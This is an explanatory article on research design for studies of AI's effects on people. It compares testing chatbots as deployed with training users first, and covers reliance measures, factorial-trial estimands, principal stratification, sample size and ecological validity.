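# Testing AI's Effects on People: Products as Deployed or Users Trained First

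## What does it mean to test an AI product as deployed, or with trained users?

Researchers studying how AI affects people usually give some participants an AI system to use on a task, then compare their results with those of people who work without it. Early on, the researchers have to decide whether to provide the system as the public gets it or teach participants to use it first. This choice comes up in studies of health chatbots, software that flags suspicious spots on X-rays, and coding assistants, and it can determine whether the same product looks useful.

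In an invented example, two teams test the same health chatbot with the same written scenario, in which a 40-year-old woman has a stiff neck and a severe headache that came on within a minute this morning. Participants play the woman and decide whether to stay home, see a family doctor this week or go to an emergency department. The right answer is the emergency department, because a headache like that can mean bleeding around the brain. Team A gives people the chatbot without any instruction. Many of them type something like "bad headache, what can I take?", get reasonable advice about painkillers, and choose to stay home. Team B first gives a 20-minute lesson that teaches people to list every symptom and how fast it began, ask what would make the situation urgent, and compare the answer with a hospital's website. Its participants mention the stiff neck, the chatbot recommends the emergency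 department, and most of them choose it. Neither team made a mistake and the software was identical, but Team A concludes that the chatbot does not help people pick the right care, while Team B concludes that it does.

In Team A's **as-deployed condition**, participants use the product with only the interface, warnings and guidance that ordinary users get. In Team B's **trained-user condition**, the researchers or an employer train participants before anyone measures their use of the AI.

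The two conditions differ mainly in where the help comes from, not in how much there is. If the chatbot opened with its own 20-minute tutorial that nobody could skip, Team A would have to leave it in. If the tutorial were optional and most people closed it, Team A's participants would have to be free to close it too, and a researcher who made them finish it would be testing trained users. Workplaces are harder to classify. A hospital may train every nurse before issuing a login, which makes the training part of ordinary use for those nurses. A study of them still belongs under the trained-user condition, because the result may not carry over to a hospital that skips the course.

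### What counts as the product

A product "as it ships" is hard to define when its users can have different models, settings and connected data. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announces a feature that lets American users link medical records and fitness data to the chatbot. Free users get one model (GPT-5.5 Instant), and paying users can have a stronger one (GPT-5.6 Sol). A guided setup helps people connect their records, and the health page offers suggested prompts. By default, a permission request appears before the system uses connected records, but users can switch it off. They can also ask health questions without connecting anything. A team that buys every participant the paid plan and links their records in advance tests a real configuration, but not the one a free user with nothing connected would see.

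Warnings are also part of the product, including the short notices that AI output may contain mistakes. Their wording is a design decision, and Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, had Americans mark which words in such notices they found helpful. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), the share of language models' answers to medical questions that carried a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. Participants in two as-deployed studies three years apart could therefore see quite different warnings, so a claim about a product "as deployed" needs to include the model version and date.

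Many evaluations don't test the product people use, because testers send their questions through an API, a programming interface that lets software query the model directly. The consumer chatbot adds hidden instructions, memory of earlier chats, tools such as web search, and rules that route a request to one model or another. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to the API and chatbot versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. Adding publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions and adjusting the available settings did not reliably close the gap.

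Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, made a similar comparison with 50 real patients' questions. Clinical content varied less than length, readability and formatting, but differences in presentation still matter because a person has to read the answer before acting on it. They also found that ChatGPT's health mode switched on for only 42 of the 50 questions, and that all eight exceptions concerned somebody else's health. Testing through the API would not have revealed this. A parent asking about a child's health may therefore get a different product from an adult asking about their own.

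Pu and colleagues entered each question word for word, as "a naive user" would. This made the input realistic, but no users took part. The patients' questions were already written, and the researchers turned off memory and asked no follow-up questions. Team A's problem was that people wrote poor questions, which only a study with human participants can detect.

The last item on the list is that ordinary users can leave. They can ignore the chatbot, search the web or phone a nurse. European law protects a version of this freedom for staff who oversee high-risk AI systems. Under the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, such a system must be provided in a form that enables these staff to decide not to use it or to override its output. An experiment that requires everyone to consult the chatbot removes a choice that ordinary users have.

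Experiments also add conditions that everyday use lacks, such as a consent form, payment, and a problem that somebody else chose. These additions can be small, as shown by the instructions that the US standards agency NIST (2025) published from a pilot of ARIA, its AI testing programme. In field testing, NIST's term for having people use AI applications in realistic settings, testers were told they could exchange as many messages as they liked, and then got a goal such as planning a meal around their own dietary restrictions. Nobody taught them how to prompt, but before each scenario they had a "Free Play" session on any topic they chose, which gave them a little practice that a first-time user at home would not have had. NIST's red teamers, who attacked the same applications, were instructed to make the safeguards fail, so their sessions did not resemble everyday use.

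Some experiments go further and replace the product with a mock-up. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice, seven of which used simulated AI. Simulation is a reasonable way to control exactly which errors people encounter. It shows how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, but that isn't enough to support a claim about a product as deployed.

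### Four kinds of instruction

"The participants received training" can mean at least four different things.

The most common sense is probably **operating and prompting**: where to click, what background to supply, how to phrase a request and how to follow up. The experiment in *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025) is a clean example. The researchers recruited people who had used ChatGPT at most once or twice, taught them a set of prompting guidelines with examples, and compared their chats before and after. (The chats ran through a custom interface, so even the "before" phase was not quite an as-deployed condition.)

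Instruction in **known limits and errors** covers what the system gets wrong and when. A teacher might explain that chatbots can invent references, or that a confident tone is weak evidence of accuracy. This is a standard part of AI literacy, the educators' term for the knowledge people need to use and judge AI. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) cites Long and Magerko's well-known list of 17 AI literacy competencies, which includes identifying AI's strengths and weaknesses.

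Training in **general reasoning** need not mention AI. People learn to look for a second source, or to ask what else could explain a set of symptoms. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) observes that the main AI literacy frameworks treat judging AI as a critical thinking task. It adds that researchers have not agreed on what critical thinking is or how to measure it, so that part of AI literacy is also unsettled.

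In **practice and feedback**, people work through cases and learn after each one whether they were right to follow the AI. The instructor often includes seeded errors, which are mistakes deliberately put into the output to see whether users catch them. Practice should be distinguished from a lecture on the AI's limits, because a person can know that chatbots make mistakes and still miss one on the screen.

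Team B's 20 minutes of training mixed prompting with general reasoning, so its result alone can't show which part produced the effect. *Framing, Judging, Steering* (2026) identifies the same problem with scoring students on a single "prompting" skill. A bad result may come from a badly specified task, a flaw the student failed to notice, or a correction too vague to fix a flaw the student did notice, and each of these failures needs different teaching. People can also be better at operating a tool than at checking its output. The pharmacy students surveyed in *Adoption of artificial intelligence tools among pharmacy students in Syria* rated the tools easy to learn but rated themselves below the midpoint of the scale at judging whether the information was credible.

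### Training, experience and expertise

User training is instruction, while **AI experience** is skill that people gain through use. Many people have a lot of experience but no training, so an as-deployed condition can include very practised users as well as beginners. A study that reports only that its participants were "untrained" therefore leaves out how experienced they were, which readers need to know. Experience can teach bad habits as well as good ones, because people who never check an AI's answers don't learn which were wrong.

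**Domain expertise** is knowledge of the task itself, such as medicine or law. A physician untrained in AI would spot the stiff neck at once, with or without a chatbot, but might not know that a long conversation can steer the chatbot's later answers. *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology* describes a survey in which most of the lung specialists had never met the term "automation bias", though most saw why it mattered clinically once they read a definition. Conversely, a software engineer who uses AI all day may know nothing about headaches. Research reports often fail to separate domain expertise from AI expertise. Raees and Papangelis, for example, sort participants into novices and "Domain/AI Users", a label that covers both the physician and the engineer.

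### Relying too much and too little

Much of the argument about training is about whether it helps people tell good AI output from bad. **Overreliance** means accepting AI output that is wrong, or delegating to the AI when one should not. **Underreliance** means rejecting output that is right. **Appropriate reliance** means accepting right output and rejecting wrong output. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that overreliance is a behaviour, so a questionnaire about trust does not measure it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) has labels for the same four outcomes, in which people accept or reject output that is right or wrong.

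| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI advice is right** | Appropriate reliance (correct adherence) | Underreliance (detrimental overriding) |
| **AI advice is wrong** | Overreliance (detrimental adherence) | Appropriate reliance (corrective overriding) |

Judging a lesson requires both rows. A lesson that only makes people warier will move them from left to right in both, which reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. A researcher who counts only the accepted errors will miss the increase in underreliance and call the lesson a success.

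The table ignores what the person thought beforehand. Someone who had already decided on the emergency department, and then read the same advice, agreed with the chatbot without necessarily relying on it. Many experimenters therefore have people answer once alone and again after seeing the advice, and then look only at cases where the first answer and the advice differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lays out the four possibilities that remain, and two fractions summarise them. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switched to the advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept their answer. Someone who switches in 7 of 10 cases of the first kind and keeps their answer in 4 of 10 of the second scores 0.7 and 0.4, so they usually accept right advice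 but often give up a right answer when the advice is wrong. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this answer-first procedure. It is a sensible way to measure reliance, but it is another departure from how the product is used, because few people write down a diagnosis before opening a chatbot.

Conversations are even harder to fit into the table. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot's output can be partly right, that people accept some of it and ignore the rest, and that influence builds up over many turns. In Team A's study, the advice about painkillers was fine for the question participants typed but wrong for the woman in the scenario, so it is unclear which row it belongs in. Ibrahim and colleagues would judge such cases by outcome and say that a person who relied on the chatbot and ended up with the wrong result has overrelied. This rule settles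 the scoring, but it counts an error as overreliance even when the cause might have been a badly asked question.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to defer to an automated system's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to aviation research, and *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the classic definition, which distinguishes omission errors, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, from commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction from the system. Automation bias is only one cause of overreliance. A participant who knows nothing about sudden headaches and has no other source to consult may accept bad advice without overriding any judgement of her own. A lesson on automation bias would help her little, though she might benefit a lot from learning what to ask.

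### The short case for each design

The as-deployed design shows how a product is affecting its users now, so anyone deciding whether to warn the public about a chatbot this month needs Team A's result. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, and they do so without 20 minutes of training from a researcher. Any confusion they bring is part of the product's effect on them. NIST defends field testing on similar grounds, saying that red teaming can expose harmful behaviour in a system but cannot show whether that behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Such tests are often called "ecologically valid". Psychologists dispute what that phrase means, but the argument for the tests doesn't depend on it.

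The trained-user design measures what could happen if people knew how to use the tool. An untrained participant may fail because of the model, the interface or a habit that a short lesson would fix, and Team A cannot tell which from its result. Team B's result shows that the chatbot could point people to the right care once they described the whole problem, which matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool along with a course. The teams' verdicts do not contradict each other because they set out to estimate different quantities, which statisticians call estimands. However, Team B's figure depends on somebody giving the lesson and people attending it.

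## What does each kind of study measure?

The two teams' estimands differ, and symbols make the difference easiest to see. Let Y(a,t) be the average score that a set of people would get on some task, where a is 1 if they have access to the AI and 0 if they don't, and t is 1 if they have had the training lesson and 0 if they haven't. The same people then have four possible averages. Nobody can observe all four, because a person who has taken the lesson can't then do the task as someone who never took it. Researchers instead assign people to the four conditions at random, a design called a 2×2 factorial trial. The groups are then alike on average before the study starts, so each group's score is a fair estimate of what everyone would have scored in that condition.

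Suppose the scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, come out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 60 | 63 |
| **AI** | 62 | 70 |

These scores give four different answers to the question of how much the AI helps:

| Quantity | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of access for untrained users | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 62 − 60 = 2 |
| Effect of access for trained users | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 70 − 63 = 7 |
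| Package effect of AI plus training | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | 70 − 60 = 10 |
| Interaction effect | [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] − [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] | 7 − 2 = 5 |

An as-deployed study estimates the 2-point effect of giving the chatbot to untrained people. A trained-user study estimates the 7-point effect if its comparison group took the same lesson and then worked without AI, but the 10-point effect if its comparison group got neither. A hospital manager choosing between buying the chatbot with its lesson and carrying on as before needs the 10-point figure, which is the effect of the whole package rather than of the chatbot alone. It consists of 2 points from untrained access, 3 points from the lesson without AI, and an interaction of 5 points that appears only when people have both. Any split of those 5 points between the AI and the lesson would be arbitrary.

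Kahan, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement*, ask researchers to say whether an effect applies with or without the other treatment, because a description of the statistics doesn't always make this clear. They also note that an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose AI raises the share of people who choose the right care from 20% to 30% without a lesson, and from 40% to 60% with one. The gain is 10 percentage points larger for people who had the lesson, but AI multiplied the share by 1.5 in both groups, so a researcher who compares ratios will find no interaction.

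Two papers with identical data can report different numbers for the interaction if they define it differently. Yates, who worked out much of the theory of factorial experiments in the 1930s, defined it as half the difference between the two access effects, as Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026) explain in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*. By that definition, the interaction in the example is 2.5. Halving is convenient because subtracting 2.5 from the average access effect of 4.5 gives the effect for untrained people (2), and adding it gives the effect for trained people (7).

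Studies also need to define "no AI." Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, tested a course-specific chatbot on econometrics students in Chile, and 95% of one comparison group said they already studied with a general AI tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini. For these students, going without the course chatbot is very different from doing a laboratory task without any AI. Scores also depend on the tasks, including how often the AI gets them wrong.

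### From a trial to a population

In the real population, only some users have had training. If 20% have had the lesson, the average effect of access across all users is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3 points. Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, suggest this kind of weighting when a treatment's effect depends on something only part of the public will get. In this example, the weighted effect is 2 + 5p, where p is the trained share, so each additional 10 percentage points of trained users adds half a point.

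The standard analysis of a factorial trial pools trained and untrained participants and compares everyone who had AI with everyone who didn't. With equal groups, this gives an effect of 4.5, which is correct for a population in which half the users are trained. If few real users are trained, it overstates the product's average benefit to users.

The 3 also rests on the assumption that the people who get trained are typical users. The trial assigned the lesson at random, so the 7 is an average over all kinds of people. Outside the trial, people sign up for courses or their employers send them. Suppose the trained 20% are enthusiasts who would have gained 6 points from the AI without any lesson. For the average untrained effect to be 2, the other 80% must gain only 1 point. If everyone would gain 7 after training, the effect in the population is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.2, because the lesson adds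 only 1 point for the enthusiasts who take it. If employers sent their weakest users instead, the effect would be above 3.

The calculation also assumes that real courses work as well as the researchers' lesson, and that one person's training doesn't affect anyone else. The second assumption can easily be wrong. When Gallegos emailed guidance on using the chatbot to half the students, 17% of the others reported getting the guidance from classmates.

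### Why the untrained group needs a session too

People who took the lesson and had no AI scored 3 points higher than people who had neither the lesson nor AI. One possible reason is that Team B's advice to list every symptom would also help somebody deciding without AI. A lesson also gets people thinking about the kind of problem they are about to face and shows them what the researchers care about. Comparing trained AI users with untrained non-users attributes all of these effects to the AI.

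To avoid that, some participants have to take the lesson and then work without AI. Many trials omit this group and compare only no AI, AI alone, and AI with guidance. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarises one such trial, in which 95 undergraduates reviewed construction-engineering material using lecture slides only, an AI assistant, or the assistant with a structured framework for prompting it. On a later test without AI, the guided group beat the slides-only group by 0.86 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread), while the unguided group beat it by 0.09. The 0.09 is an effect of access for untrained users. The 0.86 is a package effect, and because no group had the framework without the AI, we can't tell how much of it the framework would have produced by itself. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*,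 used the same three groups with law students.

The three-group design is defensible when the lesson is useless without the AI. For example, knowing where the "new chat" button is doesn't help someone work through a medical scenario without the AI, so a researcher can reasonably assume that Y(0,1) equals Y(0,0). The package effect then equals the effect for trained users. The assumption is much weaker for a lesson in checking sources or reasoning about symptoms, which could help people even without the AI.

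Even with all four groups, the trained participants get an extra 20 minutes in the study and more attention, as well as the lesson's content. Placebo training deals with this by giving everyone else a session of the same length and format, without the instruction. The idea comes from drug trials. ISIS-2, which Walwyn and colleagues describe, tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. Patients who got only one of the drugs also got a placebo for the other, and one group got two placebos. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Bocconi University that did something similar. The untrained students played the same game as the trained ones, but without the instruction or feedback.

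Blinding participants is harder with a placebo lesson than with a placebo pill, because people can usually tell whether a lesson taught them anything. Participants who learn to write prompts and then get no chatbot may also lose interest, which would lower Y(0,1) and make the AI look better than it is.

Placebo training can also distort the as-deployed result. If the session tires people or gets them thinking about symptoms, the measured effect of 2 is not quite the effect of the product as it ships. To get both a clean estimate of the interaction and an accurate as-deployed result, a study needs two more groups that get no session, one with the AI and one without.

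### Being offered an AI and using it

So far *a* has stood for access to a chatbot. People with access may never open it, so the effect of access is the effect of being offered the chatbot. That is usually the right quantity for an as-deployed study, since ordinary users are also free to ignore the product. But someone who has already decided to use the chatbot will want to know its effect on people who use it.

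Suppose only a quarter of the untrained people with access open the chatbot. If it has no effect on the rest, the whole average gain of 2 points comes from the users, who therefore gained an average of 8 points (2 ÷ 0.25). Statisticians call this an instrumental-variable estimate. It requires that nobody in the comparison group had access to the chatbot, and that access alone didn't change anyone's score, for instance by distracting them.

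Comparing people who opened the chatbot with people who didn't, instead of doing the division, can hide a real benefit. Suppose the quarter of people who open it are the ones who find the task hard. Without AI they would average 54 and the others 62, which gives the overall average of 60. The chatbot raises each user's score by 8 points, which brings their average to 62, the same as the non-users', so the comparison shows no benefit. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) explains that comparing groups defined by something that happened after random assignment doesn't measure a causal effect without further assumptions.

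Lessons have the same problem, because people skip them. In Gallegos's guidance trial, all students could use the chatbot, and about half received emails encouraging them to use it as a step-by-step tutor and to verify its answers. The emailed students scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the final exam. This is the effect of sending the emails, whether or not students read them. The emails raised the share of students who reported receiving the guidance by 58 percentage points. For students who got the guidance because of the emails, the estimated effect was 0.39 standard deviations, roughly 0.22 divided by 0.58. A university deciding whether to send such emails should expect an effect of about 0.22. The 0.39 estimate depends on the assumption that the emails affected grades only through the guidance in them, and Gallegos notes that they may also have changed how students studied in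 general.

The emails also raised the share of students who used the chatbot at all by 11 percentage points, from 49%. This complicates the result, because the improvement in grades could have come partly from students who would otherwise have ignored the chatbot and partly from students who would have used it anyway but now used it better.

### New users or better users?

If the gain comes from new users, a reminder that the tool exists might achieve as much as a course. If it comes from existing users getting better, the gain depends on what the lesson teaches.

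Comparing trained users with untrained users won't settle the matter, because the lesson changes who is in the group of users. Principal stratification, which Frangakis and Rubin proposed in 2002, starts by sorting people according to what they would do both with and without the lesson. When everybody has access to the AI and chance decides who gets trained, there are four types:

- Existing users would use the AI with or without the lesson.
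- New users would use it only after the lesson.
- Non-users would ignore it either way.
- Deterred users would use it only if they had not had the lesson, perhaps because hearing about its errors puts them off.

In the literature on people who don't take their assigned treatment, these types are called "always-takers", "compliers", "never-takers" and "defiers". Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains why sorting people this way helps. A person's type describes what she would do with or without the lesson, so the lesson can't change it. Researchers can therefore treat type like age or any other characteristic she had before the study, and comparing trained and untrained people of the same type measures a causal effect.

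Researchers can't observe a person's type directly. A trained participant who uses the AI, for example, might be an existing user or a new one. But if we assume that there are no deterred users, an assumption called monotonicity, we can calculate the share of each other type from the usage figures. Suppose that 25% of untrained people and 75% of trained people use the AI. Then 25% of the population are existing users, 25% are non-users, and the remaining 50% are new users.

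Their scores are harder to work out. In the example, training raised the average score of people with AI from 62 to 70. Suppose for simplicity that every type scores 62 without training. Two very different accounts then fit the results:

| Type | Share | Score without training | Score with training, account A | Score with training, account B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing users | 25% | 62 | 65 | 85 |
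| New users | 50% | 62 | 75 | 65 |
| Non-users | 25% | 62 | 65 | 65 |
| **Everyone** | 100% | 62 | 70 | 70 |

In account A, existing users gain only the 3 points that the lesson is worth without AI, and most of the improvement comes from new users. In account B, existing users gain 23 points and new users gain only 3. The researcher sees the same averages either way, because trained people who use the AI average about 71.7 in both accounts and trained people who don't use it average 65. A larger sample would estimate those averages more precisely but wouldn't show which account is true.

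The researcher has to add an assumption to choose between them. Jiang and Ding (2020), in *Identification of Causal Effects Within Principal Strata Using Auxiliary Variables*, discuss two common ones. The first, principal ignorability, is roughly that people's type is unrelated to their score once they are matched on measured characteristics such as age and past grades. With no characteristics to match on, this would give all trained users in the example 71.7, so existing and new users would each gain 9.7 points. That result depends on the assumption, and it would be wrong if new users tend to be more cautious people who also check the AI's output more carefully. The second approach uses an extra variable that helps predict a person's type but is unrelated to the score among people of the same type with the same characteristics. Such a variable may be hard to find, since most things that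 predict whether people use AI could also affect how well they do. *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (2016) mentions a third option, which is to assume that scores within each type follow a bell curve and use a statistical model to separate the overlapping curves.

Some statisticians object to estimating effects within principal strata at all. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* points out that a principal stratum is an unknown subset of the population, and that these estimates rely on assumptions no real experiment could prove false. A manager can't send only new users on a course if nobody can identify them. The objection is a good reason not to treat such estimates as if they came from random assignment, like the estimate of the overall 8-point gain from training. It seems less damaging when the aim is to understand why a lesson worked.

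Researchers can also rely less on assumptions by reporting a range, which is more honest than reporting a single number. In the example, existing users are a third of the trained people who use the AI, so their average score must fall between the averages of that group's bottom and top thirds. This range still assumes there are no deterred users. Another option is to observe everyone for a week before assigning the lesson. People who use the AI that week are probably existing users, provided their habits would have stayed the same. Chen and Bao used principal stratification to separate wider use from better use, and their confidence intervals were wide.

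### How many people an interaction needs

A four-group trial can estimate every effect in the example, but some much more precisely than others. The statistician Andrew Gelman derives the difference in a blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Here, N is the total number of people, split equally among the four groups, and σ is the standard deviation of scores within each group. The standard error of an estimate is roughly how far chance tends to move it from the truth.

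The pooled access effect compares the N/2 people who had AI with the N/2 who didn't, so its standard error is √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N. The interaction combines four averages, each from N/4 people, so its standard error is √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N, twice as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving one takes four times as many people. A trial therefore needs 4 times the sample to have the same chance of detecting an interaction as large as the pooled access effect. If the interaction is half that size, the standard error must be halved again, which takes 16 times the original sample.

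*Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* reports that, with a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations, detecting the interaction takes 664 people in total if it is twice as large as the main effect, 2,656 if it is equal, and 10,624 if it is half as large.

Gelman also calculates that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When such a trial finds a statistically significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times the true value. A study with too few people that reports a large benefit from training could easily be overestimating it by chance.

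In the example the interaction (5) is slightly larger than the pooled effect (4.5), which is a favourable case for detecting it. Even so, if scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, an 80% chance of detecting the interaction takes about 1,130 people, compared with about 350 for the pooled effect. If a team ran the trial with 350 people and got exactly the scores in the table, the 7-point effect for trained users would be about 3.1 times its standard error, which is statistically significant (the usual cut-off is about 2). The 2-point effect for untrained users would be only 0.9 times its standard error, which is not. The team still couldn't rule out that the lesson made no difference to the value of AI, because the interaction, the only one of these figures that tests this, would be 1.6 times its standard error and so not significant either. Many readers would nonetheless conclude from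 the two separate effects that AI works only with training.

Researchers often avoid the expense of estimating an interaction by leaving it out of their model. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, looked at 27 factorial experiments in five leading economics journals and found that 19 used a model with no interaction. Such a model has more statistical power if the interaction is zero but can lead to wrong conclusions if it isn't. Zero is a poor guess for AI and a lesson in using AI, because the lesson is meant to change what people get out of the tool. It may be a sensible guess for two unrelated drugs.

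Making the groups unequal in size doesn't help much either. For a fixed total number of students, equal groups give the smallest standard error on the interaction between AI and training if scores vary equally in each group. Asirvatham and colleagues instead put the most students in the group with both AI and training, to gain power to detect the interaction.

A team with 350 participants could skip testing the interaction between AI and training and put everyone into two as-deployed groups, one with AI and one without. That would reduce the standard error for untrained users from about 2.3 points to 1.6, which is still too large to detect a 2-point effect reliably. An 80% chance of detecting that effect would require about 1,760 people, so measuring a small as-deployed effect can take a large sample even when the study doesn't test training.

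## Do ecological and external validity settle the choice?

Psychologists have used the phrase "ecologically valid" in several senses since the 1940s, and none of them favours testing untrained users in every case. People who test untrained users often defend the design as ecologically valid, meaning roughly that it is closer to real life, but that alone doesn't make Team A's study better than Team B's.

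### Brunswik's two ideas

Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, trace the term "ecological validity" to the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work on perception. Brunswik, who coined it, used it narrowly to mean the correlation between a cue that reaches a person's senses and the thing in the world that the cue indicates.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 health questions, half of them with a link to a source. If 40 of the 50 answers with links are right, and 30 of the 50 without, the correlation between having a link and being right is about 0.22. That correlation is the link's ecological validity in Brunswik's sense.

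Now suppose a researcher who wants plenty of errors to study writes the answers herself and makes half of the linked answers and half of the unlinked ones wrong, so that links have zero correlation with accuracy. Giving linked answers more credit then doesn't help participants, whether they learned the habit at home or in a lesson. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and "Ecological Validity"*, makes the general point that the validity of an experiment's cues determines the validity of the experiment.

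Brunswik's second idea was **representative design**, which he contrasted with the usual "systematic" design of experiments (Brunswik, 1956). Psychologists already knew that they should sample people who resemble the population they care about. Brunswik wanted them to sample situations the same way, by first saying where the result should apply and then drawing tasks and settings from there.

Taken literally, this calls for testing the users a product actually has, whether or not they are trained. If a fifth of them have taken a lesson, about a fifth of the participants should have taken one too, either of their own accord or because an employer sent them. Randomly assigning the AI within a random sample of real users would give the right average benefit without anyone having to work out who signs up for courses, as they would when reweighting a factorial trial.

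A study that randomises only access to the AI wouldn't show what the lesson did for users, because nobody assigned the lesson at random. Berkowitz and Donnerstein (1982), in *External validity is more than skin deep*, argue more broadly that representative designs are inadequate for testing causal hypotheses. That seems too strong for the effect of access, which is randomised, but it is right about the lesson.

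### How the meaning spread

Other researchers soon used Brunswik's term in a much wider sense. In 1962 Martin Orne, a hypnosis researcher at Harvard Medical School, credited Brunswik in a footnote but defined ecological validity as appropriate generalisation from the laboratory to situations outside it. Kihlstrom regards both senses as legitimate.

The developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner defined ecological validity differently in 1977, as the extent to which a study's participants experience their surroundings the way the investigator supposes they do. By this standard, an unfamiliar laboratory can be ideal for studying how children react to strange places. It is a poor place to study how they behave at home because, as Bronfenbrenner noted, it makes young children more anxious. Team A would fail his test if its participants were meant to feel like worried patients but felt as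 if they were sitting an exam. Team B would pass if it set out to study people who had just had a lesson and its participants experienced the study that way.

Holleman and colleagues think the popular sense of "ecological validity" has become too vague to be useful, mainly because researchers who appeal to the "real world" seldom define it. They show how old the problem is with an 1899 dispute over Edward Thorndike's experiments, in which he timed how fast hungry cats learned to escape from boxes by pushing a latch. A critic named Mills objected that cats in small enclosures can't be expected to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without naming anything concrete that was wrong with them. Holleman and colleagues want researchers to specify the context they are interested in instead of appealing to the "real world."

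Researchers who use the as-deployed design can largely answer this criticism by specifying their target population. "American adults who asked the free version of ChatGPT a health question this month" is specific, and a team can recruit for it. Researchers often write only "real-world use", which is too vague because it also covers use by nurses who have all taken a compulsory course.

The entry on ecological validity in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is less critical of the term. It agrees that researchers often use the term as a "checkbox" for their own work or a "cudgel" against other people's, but it regards changes of meaning as normal. It recommends judging studies on several dimensions, such as setting, stimuli and responses. Team A's study would do badly on all three if it took place in a laboratory, since participants read about a headache they didn't have and then picked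 one of three options. Leaving out the lesson made only one feature of the study realistic.

Pinson, Janowski and Gross (2025), in *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity*, would rather drop the term "ecological validity". They reviewed 118 engineering publications with the term in the title or abstract. In 44 of them it never appeared in the body, and another 37 used it without defining it. Of the rest, 15 used it to mean that the study resembled everyday conditions and 11 used it to mean that the results would generalise.

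Pinson and colleagues argue that those two meanings need separate names. They recommend **mundane realism** for the resemblance between experimental and everyday conditions, and **external validity** for whether results carry over to another context. Realism describes a study's methods and validity describes its results, so making a study more realistic doesn't guarantee that its results will carry over better. To prove that added realism had this effect, researchers would have to compare their data with data from ordinary use, which are often unavailable and which observation can alter.

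Engineers may be slow to adopt the new vocabulary. Pinson and colleagues found "mundane realism" in only 16 publications in the same database, against 1,625 for "ecological validity". The distinction is still useful here because it splits the case for untrained users into two claims: that the study resembles how beginners use the product, which anyone can check by looking at the study, and that its results will hold elsewhere, which needs evidence.

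### Does the result carry over?

Donald Campbell, with Stanley, Cook and others, developed the idea of external validity in works published between 1957 and 1979. *The Art of Experimentation in the Laboratory and Online* (Wilson, Westgate and Aronson, 2025) explains the distinctions they drew between kinds of validity. A study has internal validity if only the treatment caused the difference between the groups. It has external validity if the same causal relationship holds for other people, places and times. It has construct validity if its procedures capture the concepts the researchers say they are studying.

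External validity can't favour either design until somebody specifies where the result has to hold, because the concern applies equally to trained and untrained participants. A hospital that trains its staff would go wrong by relying on the effect for untrained users, and so would a health ministry that used results from trained users to advise the general public. The interaction effect measures how much the AI's effect differs between the two groups. If it were zero, each group's result would also hold for the other.

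The usual way to find out whether a result holds in other settings is to repeat the study somewhere else. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale, an experimenter told participants to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Yale's prestige might have made people unusually compliant, so Milgram repeated the experiment in a run-down office in Bridgeport, Connecticut. Compliance was slightly lower but still high. An AI research team could similarly repeat a laboratory study with staff who have taken their employer's own course.

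Repeating a study sometimes requires changing its procedures. Wilson and colleagues give the example of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against their beliefs. In the 1950s, researchers produced it in Yale students by having them write essays defending the New Haven police, who the students thought had been brutal. Conservative residents might have felt no discomfort, so a fair repeat with them would have needed a different essay. This helps the case for training. If a researcher wants to know how *competent* use of a chatbot affects people, beginners may need a 20-minute lesson to reach the level experienced users already have. Giving the lesson only to beginners would then make the two groups more comparable.

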